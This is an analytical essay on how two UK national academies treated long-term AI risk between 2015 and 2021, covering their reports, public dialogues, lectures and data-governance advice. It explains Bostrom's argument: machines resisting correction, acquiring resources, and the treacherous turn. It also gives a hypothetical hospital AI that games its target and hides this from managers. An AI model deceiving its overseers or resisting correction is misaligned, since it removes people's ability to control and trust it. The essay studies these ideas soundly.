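# How the Royal Society and the British Academy treated long-term AI risk, 2015 to 2021

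## The two academies and the question of long-term AI risk

The Royal Society is the United Kingdom's national academy for the sciences, and the British Academy is its national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Between 2015 and 2021 they published reports, ran public lectures and advised government on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this work concerned machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and its effects on data use, skills, jobs and public trust. The academies said little about long-term AI risk, which here means harm expected from AI systems much more capable than those in use at the time, up to loss of human control or human extinction. Some of their members warned about this risk in the same years.

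### What the academies are

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is a registered charity, a national academy and a fellowship of scientists who elect new members. The British Academy, founded in 1902, is next door on Carlton House Terrace in London and has over 1,800 fellows. Fellows of the Royal Society put FRS after their names, and fellows of the British Academy use FBA.

According to the Royal Society's *About elections*, two existing fellows must sign a certificate for each candidate. One of 11 subject committees then reviews the candidate's career, full list of publications and 20 best papers, and votes on a shortlist. Council, the governing board, settles the final list, and a candidate needs two-thirds of the votes in a confidential ballot of fellows. The Society now elects up to 85 fellows a year and had around 650 candidates in 2024. The University of Toronto gives an earlier limit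 of 52. The British Academy's *How our Fellowship works* describes a similar process through 21 subject sections, which seek independent assessments from scholars of international standing before Council and the annual general meeting decide. The Academy elects up to 58 UK fellows a year.

Both academies elect fellows for their contributions to a field, not for their opinions on policy. Fellows can therefore disagree sharply about AI, and a fellow may have been elected for work in an unrelated field such as astronomy or crystallography.

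Government pays for most of what the academies do. The Royal Society's annual report for 2024/25, *Standing up for science* (2025), puts its income at £157.6 million, of which £117.5 million came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The British Academy depends even more on DSIT. Its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2026) shows that DSIT provided £55.74 million of the £62.49 million it received in grants, and that grants made up 92% of all income. Most of this money goes to researchers. The Royal Society spent £112.6 million on research grants in 2024/25, compared with £9.3 million on its entire strategic priority of influence in the UK and abroad.

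DSIT was created in 2023, so these figures describe the present arrangement, not the one from 2015 to 2021. But the dependence predates DSIT. In 2017/18 its predecessor, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, gave the British Academy £14 million to secure its long-term future in its building.

The Royal Society holds that its authority in scientific matters comes from the eminence of its fellows and its independence from government. Its *Funding and finances* presents a variety of funding sources as the safeguard of that independence, but about three quarters of the Society's income comes from one government department, so its funding is less varied than that implies. The stronger safeguard is that fellows, not ministers, elect the Council.

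Academy advice has no legal force, and ministers are free to ignore it. The British Academy states that it is not a public body, though it handles public funds. Both academies rely on reputation and access. They answer government consultations, brief officials and work with departments on particular projects, and some fellows hold office (Sir Patrick Vallance, science minister in the government that took power in 2024, is a Fellow of the Royal Society). The Royal Society reports that key recommendations from its work on land use and on large-scale energy storage are now government policy. This is the Society's own account of its influence, but it gives a fair idea of how such a body succeeds, which is by making specific recommendations that departments can adopt.

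### How an academy makes a report

A report begins with scoping, when the academy decides what question to ask. At the Royal Society this is the job of the Science Policy Committee, a standing committee of Council that the Society says "determines and directs" its policy programme. *Science Policy Centre*, a 2010 prospectus from the Society, records that the equivalent body was then an advisory group under Lord Krebs, a zoologist. The Society launched its machine learning project in November 2015 to study the technology's potential over the next 5 to 10 years, and that scope left no obvious place for a question about later decades.

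The academy next appoints a working group, the panel of experts that oversees the project. The appendix to the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) lists 14 members, of whom five were Fellows of the Royal Society and one was a Fellow of the British Academy. The rest came from universities and companies and belonged to neither fellowship. Members served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and declared conflicts of interest. Academy staff ran the project from day to day.

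The academies gather evidence in several ways. For its machine learning project, the Royal Society took written submissions, held expert workshops and supported a public dialogue, in which members of the public learn about a technology through structured discussions and give considered views. The Academy of Medical Sciences, a sister body, says it normally opens a major study with a public call for evidence. Academies also commission research. For a recent report on public trust in science for policymaking, the British Academy paid for two new research projects, with case studies on genetic modification, clean air zones and mpox. It tested the findings at a series of events and had a working group write the synthesis.

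Four external reviewers then read the draft of the 2017 report. Their task was to referee its technical content and presentation. The Royal Society did not ask them to endorse its conclusions or recommendations, so their involvement is not evidence that they agreed with either.

Council approval is the last step, after which a panel's text becomes a publication of the academy. Council's members are the Society's trustees in charity law. The statutes of the Royal Society (2025) set their number at 20 to 24 and require them to decide for themselves any matter that is novel, risky, contentious or of reputational significance. These are the current rules, but according to the 2010 prospectus, Council already reviewed major reports then.

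A procedure like this favours claims that a mixed panel can agree on and trustees are willing to defend. It can still cover contested technologies that nobody has yet deployed. In September 2009 the Society published a report on geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate), a subject it described as "decidedly taboo" until shortly before. Twelve experts under the oceanographer John Shepherd spent a year on the report. They sorted the proposals into techniques that remove carbon dioxide and techniques that reflect sunlight, and concluded that neither offered a quick fix. However, they had physical proposals to compare, whereas a group on superintelligence would have had mostly arguments.

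### Academy positions, guest speakers and individual fellows

Readers of the academies' work on AI can easily attribute a view to the wrong party. An academy's own position is what it publishes in its own name after its approval procedure, such as the recommendations of a report that its Council has approved. Even that position may not stay current. The Royal Society's web page for its machine learning project, *Machine learning*, now carries a notice that its content may not represent the Society's current position.

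Speakers at academy events speak for themselves. An invitation to lecture on superintelligence shows only that the academy thinks the subject worth a lecture. Similarly, a conference report that summarises what participants said should not be taken as the academy's own view. Membership of a working group is a less obvious case. Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, sat on the machine learning group, but we cannot tell from its report what he would have written alone, or from his interviews what the group concluded.

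Fellows also write books, sign letters and found research centres on their own account. Martin Rees, the astronomer who was president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010, has campaigned for research on threats to human survival without committing the Society to anything. New fellows of the Royal Society promise to work for its good and to observe its statutes and code of conduct, but they do not promise to share its views on policy. The British Academy has no statutory authority over its fellows. Fellows' warnings about AI are therefore not evidence of their academy's position, and fellows may have been concerned even when their academy was silent.

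### The argument for long-term risk after 2014

The best-known statement of the case, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), appeared a year before the academies began their work on machine learning. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, drew together ideas that a small number of researchers had discussed for decades. The AI systems of the time were narrow AI, meaning that each performed one kind of task, such as recognising images. The Royal Society still classed machine learning as narrow AI in 2017. Bostrom was concerned with two further possibilities: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to perform the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, and superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. His argument can be set out in four steps.

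1. Machines may come to exceed human ability. Human brains work under biological limits: a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles, and people can copy software but not an expert. A machine that was good at designing machines could also help to improve its successors, a possibility that the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a ratio. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied to it, divided by the difficulty of making further gains. If the machine supplies more and more of the effort, and the difficulty does not rise as fast, growth accelerates.

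2. Capability does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means to an end, and skill at finding means does not settle which ends are worth having. His stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could understand perfectly well that its makers wanted something else and still have no reason to care.

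3. Many different goals give a machine the same reasons to gain resources and to resist correction. A machine that someone has switched off makes no paperclips, and it proves no theorems and cures no diseases either. A machine whose goal someone has altered will no longer pursue the old one. More energy, materials and computing power help with almost any aim. These are what Bostrom called convergent instrumental goals. They require no malice, fear or consciousness, only a system that plans well towards an end.

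4. The makers must therefore solve the problem of control beforehand. The control problem is the problem of ensuring that a machine more capable than its makers still does what they intend. Ordinary engineering proceeds by trial and correction, but step 3 implies that a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goal would work against correction. Testing may not expose the fault, because a machine that understood its situation would have reason to behave well while it was weak and to change course once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

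If all four steps hold, the result is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss would include a future in which people survive but never regain control of their own affairs.

The argument depends on several steps, and a critic needs to reject only one. One may doubt that AGI is possible, that a system built by training would pursue any goal as single-mindedly as the paperclip machine does, or that the change would come too fast for people to correct mistakes on the way. A critic could also accept every step and still deny that the matter is urgent. Bostrom gave no firm date, but he reported surveys in which the median respondent put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The horizon that the Royal Society chose in November 2015 ended between 2020 and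 2025. On the survey estimates, human-level machine intelligence was unlikely within that horizon but more likely than not within the lifetime of people who were students at the time.

### Timeline of academy documents and events

- May 2015: the Royal Society holds a conference on machine learning; the conference report carries the date 22 May.
- November 2015: the Royal Society launches its policy project on machine learning.
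- 2016: the Royal Society publishes *Progress and research in cybersecurity*.
- April 2017: the Royal Society publishes *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example*. The polling company Ipsos MORI reports in the same year on the public dialogue.
- 2017: the two academies publish *Data management and use*, in which they propose a stewardship body, an independent institution to oversee how data use is governed.
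- 2018: the Royal Society runs the You and AI lectures and publishes the AI Narratives report, on how fiction and the media portray AI. The two academies publish a joint review of the evidence on AI and work.
- 2019: the Royal Society publishes *Explainable AI*, a policy briefing on how far people can understand the decisions of AI systems.
- 2020: the Royal Society publishes *Digital technology and the planet*, on computing and carbon emissions.

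## The public dialogue, the You and AI lectures and the AI Narratives report

In 2016, while its working group was preparing the 2017 report on machine learning, the Royal Society had the polling company Ipsos MORI study public attitudes to the technology. Two further projects reached the public in 2018. You and AI was a season of lectures and panels, and AI Narratives, a joint project with a Cambridge research centre, studied the stories people tell about intelligent machines. The public had more say in some of this work than in the Society's reports, so it is a good place to look for worries about long-term AI risk that the experts had not raised.

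### How Ipsos MORI ran the study

The results appeared in Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017). The company used three methods:

- A survey. Between 22 January and 8 February 2016, interviewers questioned 978 people aged 15 and over in their homes across Great Britain. The company weighted the answers to match the population.
- Dialogues in four places. In March 2016, 28 people in London and 27 in Birmingham each gave up a Friday evening and the following Saturday. Smaller groups met for a single evening, with ten people in Oxford and eight in Huddersfield. Recruiters looked for people familiar with technology in Oxford, and for people who relied heavily on public services in Huddersfield.
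- An online community. 244 people signed up for five weeks of activities spread over three months. They had volunteered and had taken part in other research before, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

The dialogues involved 73 people in all, too few for percentages to mean much. They were meant to find out why people held their views, while the survey measured how common some of those views were.

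### What the survey found

Only 9% of respondents had heard of the term "machine learning", and only 3% felt that they knew a great deal or a fair amount about it. Many more knew of its uses. Interviewers read out eight examples, and 89% of people had heard of at least one. Respondents then compared the risks and benefits of each:

| Application | Had heard of it | Benefits greater | Equal | Risks greater |
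|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 76% | 54% | 27% | 13% |
| Driverless vehicles | 75% | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Facial recognition to catch criminals | 73% | 61% | 18% | 15% |
| Advertisements based on web browsing | 66% | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Analysis of medical records for diagnosis | 47% | 40% | 23% | 30% |
| Military robots that make their own decisions | 44% | 22% | 23% | 48% |
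| Robots that help in the home, for example with older people | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Computers that invest in the stock market | 30% | 18% | 31% | 41% |

People were evenly divided on machine learning in general, with 29% thinking its benefits outweighed its risks, 29% thinking the reverse, and 36% thinking the two were equal. They were warier of it than of science as a whole, since 55% had said in an earlier survey that the benefits of science outweighed any harm. But only 8% thought that government should act against its development, for example with laws to discourage research. The most popular option, at 37%, was to let private companies develop it, subject to rules.

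Military robots worried the largest share of people. Better-off respondents were generally more favourable to the technology, but military robots were an exception. In the highest social grades, 56% thought the risks of these robots outweighed the benefits, compared with 37% in the lowest.

The survey included a small experiment on human control. Half the sample imagined giving their retirement savings to a firm whose computer chose and made investments without human approval. The other half imagined the same firm with a human adviser who decided whether to authorise each investment. In the first group, 44% were "not at all comfortable", compared with 25% in the second. With 489 people in each group, that gap is much too large to be chance. But 62% were still not very or not at all comfortable with the supervised version, compared with 73% for the automatic one.

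### The four concerns in the dialogues

Participants in the dialogues discussed machine learning through case studies in health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art. The examples included cancer screening, robot carers, driverless cars, police predictions of where crime would occur, and computer-written poetry. Ipsos MORI grouped participants' worries under four headings.

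- Harm. Participants wanted driverless cars to pass tests on icy roads, in heavy rain and with sudden obstacles before anyone allowed them into traffic. In Birmingham they compared 1,000 deaths a year caused by human drivers with 500 caused by faulty machines. For many of them, driverless vehicles would have to cause no accidents at all.
- Replacement. They expected machines to take over skilled jobs as well as manual ones, and some feared mass unemployment. They also thought that people would lose skills through relying on technology, as they had already stopped reading maps and memorising phone numbers.
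- Impersonal services. They wanted a human doctor to make the final diagnosis and to tell the patient. Many rejected robot carers because care, in their view, depended on a human relationship. Some also feared losing activities that they valued, such as driving or writing poetry.
- Restricted choice. They worried that a machine would generalise about them from data on other people and then label them. A poor film recommendation did little harm, but similar errors in schooling or policing could shape someone's life.

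Medical diagnosis was the most popular of the case studies, and self-driving cars seemed to carry the greatest risk to society. Participants found risks easier to name than benefits, but none rejected machine learning altogether.

The participants judged each application mainly by its purpose. They wanted to know who was behind it, who would benefit and whether anyone needed it. Most had little interest in how the algorithms worked and regarded the technology itself as neutral. They assumed that experts understood it and that nobody would keep using a system that failed. One Birmingham participant compared this to trusting a pilot without knowing how to fly.

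This attitude limits what we can learn from the dialogues about long-term AI risk. Bostrom argues that a machine could be dangerous because of how it pursues its goal, even if everyone who built and used it meant well. People who leave technical safety to experts will seldom raise such a danger, so their silence gives the experts no reason to think the danger is small.

### Whether the design could have revealed worry about extinction

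None of the survey questions mentioned extinction, superintelligence or AGI. A respondent worried about any of these would have had to raise it unprompted, and several features of the study made that unlikely.

The project looked only 5 to 10 years ahead, and so did its case studies. Ipsos MORI also left robotics and drones, employment, and automated decisions in government out of detailed discussion. Military robots had worried more people than any other application in the survey, but they were not among the case studies for the dialogues, so the discussions lacked the example most likely to raise the subject of machines that act against people.

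Many participants began by picturing robots that could learn. After further discussion, most were clear that machine learning was not the same as AI and that it needed people to supply the data and the programming. This was a reasonable way to explain the systems of 2016, but it also gave anyone worried about more capable machines a reason to think their worry was off topic.

The survey also defined risk narrowly. Before asking about risks and benefits, interviewers explained that a computer's learning process "is not always perfect" and that this could be dangerous if a computer made a decision instead of a human. This describes a machine that makes mistakes, whereas the control problem is mostly about a machine that makes very few and is good at achieving something its makers did not want. The question gave respondents no way to say that they were more worried because they expected computers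 to soon learn almost perfectly.

The use of everyday examples may have made systemic risk harder to see. One critic quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (2017), an article on the Society's work, complained that new technologies are so often presented as "personal" that people find it harder to see systemic risk. This was true of the dialogues, where participants started from their own experience and found it much easier to discuss effects on themselves than effects on society. But only 9% of the public had heard of machine learning, so the organisers probably had to start with everyday examples.

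However, participants could still raise subjects that the design excluded from detailed treatment. They talked about employment, one of those subjects, so often that replacement became one of the four main concerns. If fear of a machine takeover had been equally strong and widespread, it would probably have come up too. The comparison is imperfect, because a self-checkout could easily make people think of their own jobs, while nothing under discussion was as closely connected to extinction. I think the study gives weak evidence that extinction was not one of participants' foremost concerns, and no evidence of what they would have said if asked about it.

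A better test would have taken little extra work. One more survey question could have measured how many people worried about machines escaping human control, and a session in the dialogues could have set out the arguments on both sides. The Society would then have known how common the worry was, though not whether it was justified.

### What participants said about control

No participant quoted by Ipsos MORI mentioned human extinction or machines ruling over people. The company published selected remarks, not transcripts, so someone may have raised these subjects without being quoted. Several quoted remarks were about control in some form.

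The comment closest to the control problem came from a participant in Birmingham, who wondered during a discussion of machine ethics whether a machine that had been taught ethics, and then went on teaching itself, might "transform the ethics into something you didn't expect". That is one way to lose control of a learning system, because further learning can change the goal its makers gave it. A participant in London asked how anyone could give a robot free rein when people themselves did not agree on ethical dilemmas. This is a separate difficulty, since makers who knew exactly how to instil a goal would still have to choose one.

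Other participants described people gradually handing control to machines because it was convenient, rather than losing it in a struggle. One Londoner thought that people were "giving our responsibilities away to machines" and expected lower skills and higher unemployment as a result. Some participants counted relinquishing control to machines among the risks to society.

Another London participant feared machines that were too obedient. The participant suggested that those in power, given a choice between a disobedient human and an obedient robot, would pick the robot and use it against anyone who spoke out. A small but vocal minority in every group also suspected that machines were meant to replace people, and thought that government and business wanted more control over the public. This is almost the reverse of Bostrom's worry, because the machine does exactly what its owners want, so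 solving the control problem would not help and might make things worse.

The online community came to the subject through a discussion of what risk meant. Members thought that machine learning differed from the ordinary risks of life because it involved handing a decision to something else without knowing how it would reach its answer. One of their remedies was that humans should be able to override the machine and take control at any time. This is sensible for a driverless car, but it is disputed whether humans could override the machines in Bostrom's argument, since a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to prevent it.

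Many participants doubted that machines could become so capable. One in Birmingham said, "It can never be as big as the brain". Others thought that human behaviour was too random to predict, that a machine could not judge context, or that it could only mimic art. Anyone who holds one of these views rejects the first step of the argument for long-term risk.

The question of control still appeared in later presentations of the study. In November 2017, a speaker at the Foundation for Science and Technology (2017) used the findings and included "Who is in control?" on a slide of questions about technology, with a note that the answers would depend on context. The question could refer to a company, a government or the machine itself. The Society had also presented the study in 2016 at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. There, according to the abstract of *People and machines*,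 people's key questions included why machine learning was used, for what purpose and who stood to gain or lose.

### The You and AI lectures, 2018

In October 2017 the Royal Society announced that it would produce a public lecture series with DeepMind, which Google owned (Royal Society, 2017). DeepMind also supported the series, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, gave the opening lecture. A steering group led by Angela McLean FRS, a mathematical biologist, oversaw the lectures for the Society.

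The low awareness of machine learning in the Ipsos MORI survey was part of the reason for the series. The Royal Society (2018) cited it in April, when it announced the first events, and argued that AI researchers and the public needed to engage with each other. The original plan was for four dates at the Society's building in London, followed by larger events elsewhere. When the Royal Society (2018) completed the programme in June, it ran to seven events, five of them at the Society's building:

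- 30 April: Demis Hassabis on the history, capabilities and frontiers of AI.
- 3 May: a panel on applications of AI in healthcare, science and robotics. The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy FRS led it, with experts from Microsoft, Apple and universities.
- 11 June: Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Harvard, on algorithmic fairness, meaning how to define and achieve fair treatment in decisions made by computer.
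- 17 July: Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, on what biases in machine learning mean for inequality.
- 11 September: the economist Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, on AI and work.
- 28 October: a public question session at the Royal Exchange in Manchester on concerns and aspirations for AI.
- 11 December: a session on the same theme at the Barbican in London.

The lecture subjects match the Ipsos MORI findings fairly well. Stiglitz's lecture corresponds to the fear of being replaced by a machine, and those by Dwork and Crawford correspond to the fear of being labelled by one. Two of the five events at the Society were therefore about bias or fairness, and none in the announced programme was devoted to AGI, safety or long-term risk. In April the Society had promised speakers from philosophy, anthropology, economics and law, but it named no philosopher among the lecturers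 in June. A philosopher would have been the obvious person to present an argument like Bostrom's.

The opening lecture was the most natural place for AGI to come up, because Hassabis had founded DeepMind to build general AI and the title of his lecture referred to the frontiers of the field. The Royal Society's advance notice, *You and AI* (2018), promised an overview of AI and "the potential future it offers to society", with an emphasis on scientific discovery. This notice and those for the other lectures describe only what was planned, so they do not show whether a speaker or an audience member raised long-term risk.

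The public could choose the subject mainly in the two question sessions at the end. For the Barbican event, the Royal Society's *You and AI presented by Professor Brian Cox* (2018) invited questions about the challenges and opportunities of "the next decade". It suggested three: whether AI would affect jobs, what risks it might pose to society, and whether people could train AIs to make moral decisions. A question about extinction could have fitted under risks to society, and training AIs to make moral decisions is close to the control problem. But the horizon was still ten years, as in the Ipsos MORI study.

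Brian Cox, a physicist and broadcaster, was to host the Barbican panel. Its members were Peter Donnelly FRS, a statistician who had chaired the working group for the 2017 report; Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur; and Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. Adrian Hilton of the University of Surrey was to show how machine learning can turn a camera into a 3D motion-capture device. The Society presented none of them as a specialist in AGI or long-term safety.

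McLean explained the thinking behind the series in both of the 2018 announcements. Machine learning and AI "aren't decades away", she said, and were already changing people's lives. This was true of the systems she had in mind, and it was a useful correction for an audience that thought of AI as science fiction. But it also implied a definition of AI as technology already in use, which would leave human-level machine intelligence out of the discussion. In the surveys that Bostrom reported, the median date for an even chance of such intelligence was still about two decades away in 2018.

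Her account of public opinion was somewhat more positive than the evidence. She said people viewed the potential of AI in policing favourably. Most survey respondents did support using facial recognition to catch criminals. But participants in the dialogues mostly thought crime prediction was a good idea that would not work in practice, and the online community ranked it joint last of nine applications for usefulness. The concerns she mentioned were jobs and physical harm, such as accidents with self-driving cars.

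Around the time of the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the Royal Society (2023) described the series in much the same terms, listing You and AI among its work on "near-term challenges". A list of speakers cannot show whether DeepMind's support influenced the choice of subjects.

### The AI Narratives project

The Society's partner in AI Narratives was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. According to the Royal Society's *AI narratives*, the archived web page for the project, the partners held four workshops. These covered:

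- which stories about intelligent machines are most common, and where they came from;
- how public stories about other complex technologies developed, and what effects they had;
- how stories influence the development of AI, and what part the arts and the media play;
- what all this means for researchers and for people who communicate science.

The Society returned to the last of these subjects at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) in 2019, with a session on how researchers could help the public discuss AI. It published the notes from the session as *Communicating AI*.

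The Society's main claim on the project page is that hundreds of years of stories about humans and machines have shaped how people think of AI, typically as "an embodied, super-human intelligence". In its view, the same stories affect what societies find worrying or exciting about new technology, and a well-founded public dialogue would help to maintain confidence in AI systems and secure their benefits.

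The page gives no evidence for the claim, but the Ipsos MORI study allows a partial check. The study supports the part about bodies, because participants often took machine learning to mean robots that learn. It gives less support to the part about superhuman intelligence, because the participants who doubted that a computer could ever match the brain, understand a patient or write a real poem if anything underestimated machines. People may still believe in superhuman AI while thinking of machine learning as something much more modest. The survey had no questions that mentioned AI by name, so its results don't show whether they do.

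The role of stories is also hard to establish. Among people who had heard of at least one application in the survey, 75% had come across such technology through mainstream media and 21% through entertainment, including books, films and games. These figures may understate the influence of fiction, because interviewers asked about particular technologies, such as driverless cars, and people may not remember where their general picture of an intelligent machine came from. Journalists may also borrow their images from films. A convincing test would compare people who had seen different stories, or measure opinions before and after people saw one.

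Even if the claim is right and people do get their ideas of superhuman AI from fiction, those ideas could still be true. Jules Verne wrote about a voyage to the Moon about a century before anyone went there, and his novel was not evidence for or against the trip being possible. Someone who picks up a belief from a film may have poor grounds for it, but whether the belief is true depends on arguments and evidence about machines.

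The Society's wording here treats two ideas as one: embodied intelligence, meaning a robot, and super-human intelligence, meaning a machine that thinks better than people do. Stories usually combine them, but the scholarly argument for long-term risk requires only superior intelligence. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for instance, does not need a humanoid body. Explaining to the public that real AI does not look like the robots in films corrects a mistake about bodies but does not answer that argument. The project page does not distinguish the fictional robot from the argument about control, so a reader could easily conclude that an objection to one also refutes the other.

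A more practical complaint about stories is that exaggerated hopes and fears draw attention away from real problems. The Royal Society made a similar claim in 2023, writing that hype risked distracting from privacy, bias, misinformation and the effects of AI on work. This is true only if attention is limited and concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about another. The 2016 dialogues offer little support for this. Participants brought images of robots with them and still spent their time discussing jobs, care, privacy and unfair labels. But organisers had chosen the examples and kept the discussion close to the present, so we cannot tell what would have happened in a freer conversation.

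The argument about distraction also depends on the long-term danger being unreal, very unlikely or beyond anyone's power to reduce. Someone who accepts Bostrom's four steps could equally regard a season of lectures on bias and jobs as the distraction. Research on narratives can explain why people find one risk more vivid than another, but it cannot establish which risk is greater.

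## Joint work on governance and employment, and the academies' output to 2021

While the Royal Society held public events on AI, it also worked with the British Academy on advice for government. Their 2017 joint report was about data governance, meaning the laws, institutions and professional customs that determine how organisations may collect, share and use data. In 2018 they reviewed the research on AI and employment. The work on data helped create a new government body, so it best shows what the academies thought AI policy should cover.

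### The report on data governance

Ottoline Leyser FRS, a plant biologist, and Genevra Richardson FBA, a legal scholar, led the working group. It sat from August 2016 to March 2017, according to the Royal Society's committee records (*Professor Genevra Richardson CBE FBA*). The academies published the 95-page report in June 2017. In *Data management and use*, Leyser and Richardson (2017) asked who would gain most from collecting and acting on data, and who would bear most of the risk.

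They thought the problem was that each sector had developed its own rules. *Data management and use* (2017), a Royal Society post introducing the report, described these rules as a patchwork that took too little account of what happens when organisations connect data across sectors. A record of someone's shopping may seem harmless until an insurer combines it with information about their health. This makes it hard to draw up a fixed list of sensitive data.

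The academies recommended a set of principles for every system of data governance, with the promotion of human flourishing above the rest. Davis (2018), in *The importance of governance in today’s data driven world*, explained as the British Academy's head of policy that this phrase covered wellbeing and the need for individuals and communities to thrive. It was deliberately broad. In a dispute, it was supposed to remind people that data should serve society and not the reverse. Beneath it were four more practical principles:

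- protect the rights and interests of individuals and groups;
- make trade-offs openly, accountably and inclusively;
- look for good practice, and learn from success and failure;
- strengthen existing democratic governance.

The academies also recommended the stewardship body, which would watch over the whole system. Existing regulators would keep their powers, including the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the new body would look for gaps between them. In the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use*, the principles take up eight pages, while the functions of governance and the body to oversee them take up about three times as many. It was chiefly a proposal about institutions. In a later submission to government, the British Academy and Royal Society set out the functions again:

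- Anticipate, monitor and evaluate: consider alternative futures, manage risks and keep pace with change.
- Build practices and set standards: help good methods to spread quickly between sectors.
- Clarify, enforce and remedy: gather evidence, settle arguments, grant permissions, punish misuse and put right any harm.

They wanted the body to be independent of government, industry, universities and civil society, yet close enough to decisions to influence them.

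Most of those who sent in evidence already worked with data. The Royal Society's *Submissions to our Call for Evidence* lists 18 respondents, 16 of them organisations. Health bodies such as the Wellcome Trust and the National Data Guardian formed the largest group, and the others included statisticians, privacy campaigners and techUK, a trade association. The list includes no centre for research on existential risk. The academies had asked about changes in how people use, process and perceive data, so such a centre would have had little reason to respond.

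### A harm the framework catches and one it misses

Suppose a hospital gives a company patient records so that it can develop a test for eye disease, and the company later uses them to work out which people will cost an insurer most. The academies' framework could deal with this at several points. The patients have rights and interests in their records, and nobody discussed the second use with them. A body responsible for anticipating problems could have foreseen that use. Standards for sharing data could have restricted the company to the agreed purpose, and a regulator could punish the breach.

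The framework could also expose gaps in the law. At the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use* seminar in October 2017, participants noted that data protection rules do not apply to anonymised data. They also found gaps in the rules on information that companies derive from personal data, and they wanted a body to coordinate the regulators. As an example of past mistakes, they cited care.data, an NHS plan to pool patient records from family doctors that had collapsed the year before.

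Suppose a company trains a very capable system to run hospitals, with the goal of reducing waiting times. The company uses accurate records and has every patient's consent. The system finds that it can meet its target by steering people with complicated illnesses elsewhere. It also predicts that managers would change its instructions if they noticed, causing it to miss the target, so it hides the practice from them. This is the control problem on a small scale. Nobody has misused any data, so the Information Commissioner has nothing to penalise. The fault is in the goal and in the system's skill at pursuing it, and the academies' principles don't apply to either.

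A dangerous system might not need data about people. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. It was harmless, but a body that governed data would have had almost nothing to inspect. Rules about capability would require a developer to find out what a system can do and whether its operators can still correct it, regardless of where its training data came from.

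The framework did leave some room for this sort of question. The academies expected the stewardship body to investigate novel issues and anticipate the consequences of today's decisions. A far-sighted director could have cited that expectation, or the harm to human flourishing from a machine that works against people, as a reason to study advanced AI. But nothing obliged the body to do so, and some of the academies' methods suited only harms that people can recover from. The Society's post mentioned a self-driving car crash as a case that governance needed to resolve. Investigators can study a crash and change the rules before the next one, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns a failure that might leave nobody able to change them.

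One member of the working group, Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive of techUK, did connect data governance with the control of machines. Quoted in the British Academy's press release *New governance needed for data use in 21st Century* (2017), he observed that machines already outperformed people at tasks such as playing Go and piloting aircraft, and he wanted "effective mechanisms to ensure we have full control over such machines". He expected a data stewardship body to provide them but did not explain how, and the second hospital example suggests that good data practice would not be enough. His remark was his own and not a finding of the report.

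There were still good reasons to start with data. Britain had a data protection law, a regulator to enforce it and real cases of harm to learn from. Most machine learning also depends on data, so restrictions on data affect which systems companies can build. In its April 2017 report, the Royal Society had also advised against governance structures for machine learning as such and preferred to deal with particular uses separately, so data were the obvious remaining thing to govern.

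### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Ada Lovelace Institute

The government responded within five months. In the November 2017 Budget it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to promote safe and ethical innovation in AI and other data-driven technologies. Theresa May, then prime minister, gave more details of the £9 million centre in January 2018.

Davis, who worked for one of the academies and so had a reason to claim credit, called the CDEI "in part a direct response" to the academies' recommendation. AIhub's *Using data for the public good* (2020), an article written from within the CDEI, also says that the 2017 report helped start the process. The timing fits too, so the academies very probably had some influence, though other organisations were calling for similar bodies.

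The British Academy and Royal Society had proposed a body independent of government, whereas ministers created the CDEI and would receive its recommendations. The academies still welcomed the plan when the government consulted on it in 2018. They supported putting the CDEI on a statutory footing without giving it regulatory powers, and suggested that regulators might eventually have to consult it. They also asked for public dialogue to be more prominent.

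None of their other suggestions would have led the CDEI to study systems much more capable than those of 2018. They thought that many of its six proposed areas of work concerned problems and few concerned opportunities. For early projects, they suggested working with insurers on the ethical use of AI, with consumer bodies on rights over data, and with media regulators on the reliability of digital content. These were sensible choices for a new organisation that needed to build relationships with regulators. Davis feared that the CDEI would become a talking shop producing one-off reports on "single abstract issues", and superintelligence could easily have been dismissed as such an issue.

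The academies listed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority among the bodies from which the CDEI could learn, and participants at the 2017 seminar had praised it for acting early and keeping public debate constructive. The authority licenses fertility clinics and research on embryos, and a laboratory cannot legally do this work without a licence. The academies cited it for its experience with an emerging technology and did not propose licences for AI.

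The academies expected the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, to take a longer view than the CDEI. In their reply to the consultation, they saw the CDEI as dealing with challenges and opportunities already known or anticipated, while the institute would have "scope to look further ahead". The institute grew out of plans by the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, for an independent convention on the ethics of data and AI. Both academies worked with the Foundation on those plans, as did the Wellcome Trust, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The academies described themselves as partners in the new institute, which they did not lead.

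Under this division of labour, the institute could have studied long-term AI risk. But the academies expected it to study the consequences of "data sciences", which again made data the starting point. A researcher there could have taken up the control problem without contradicting the academies, but little in their advice suggested doing so.
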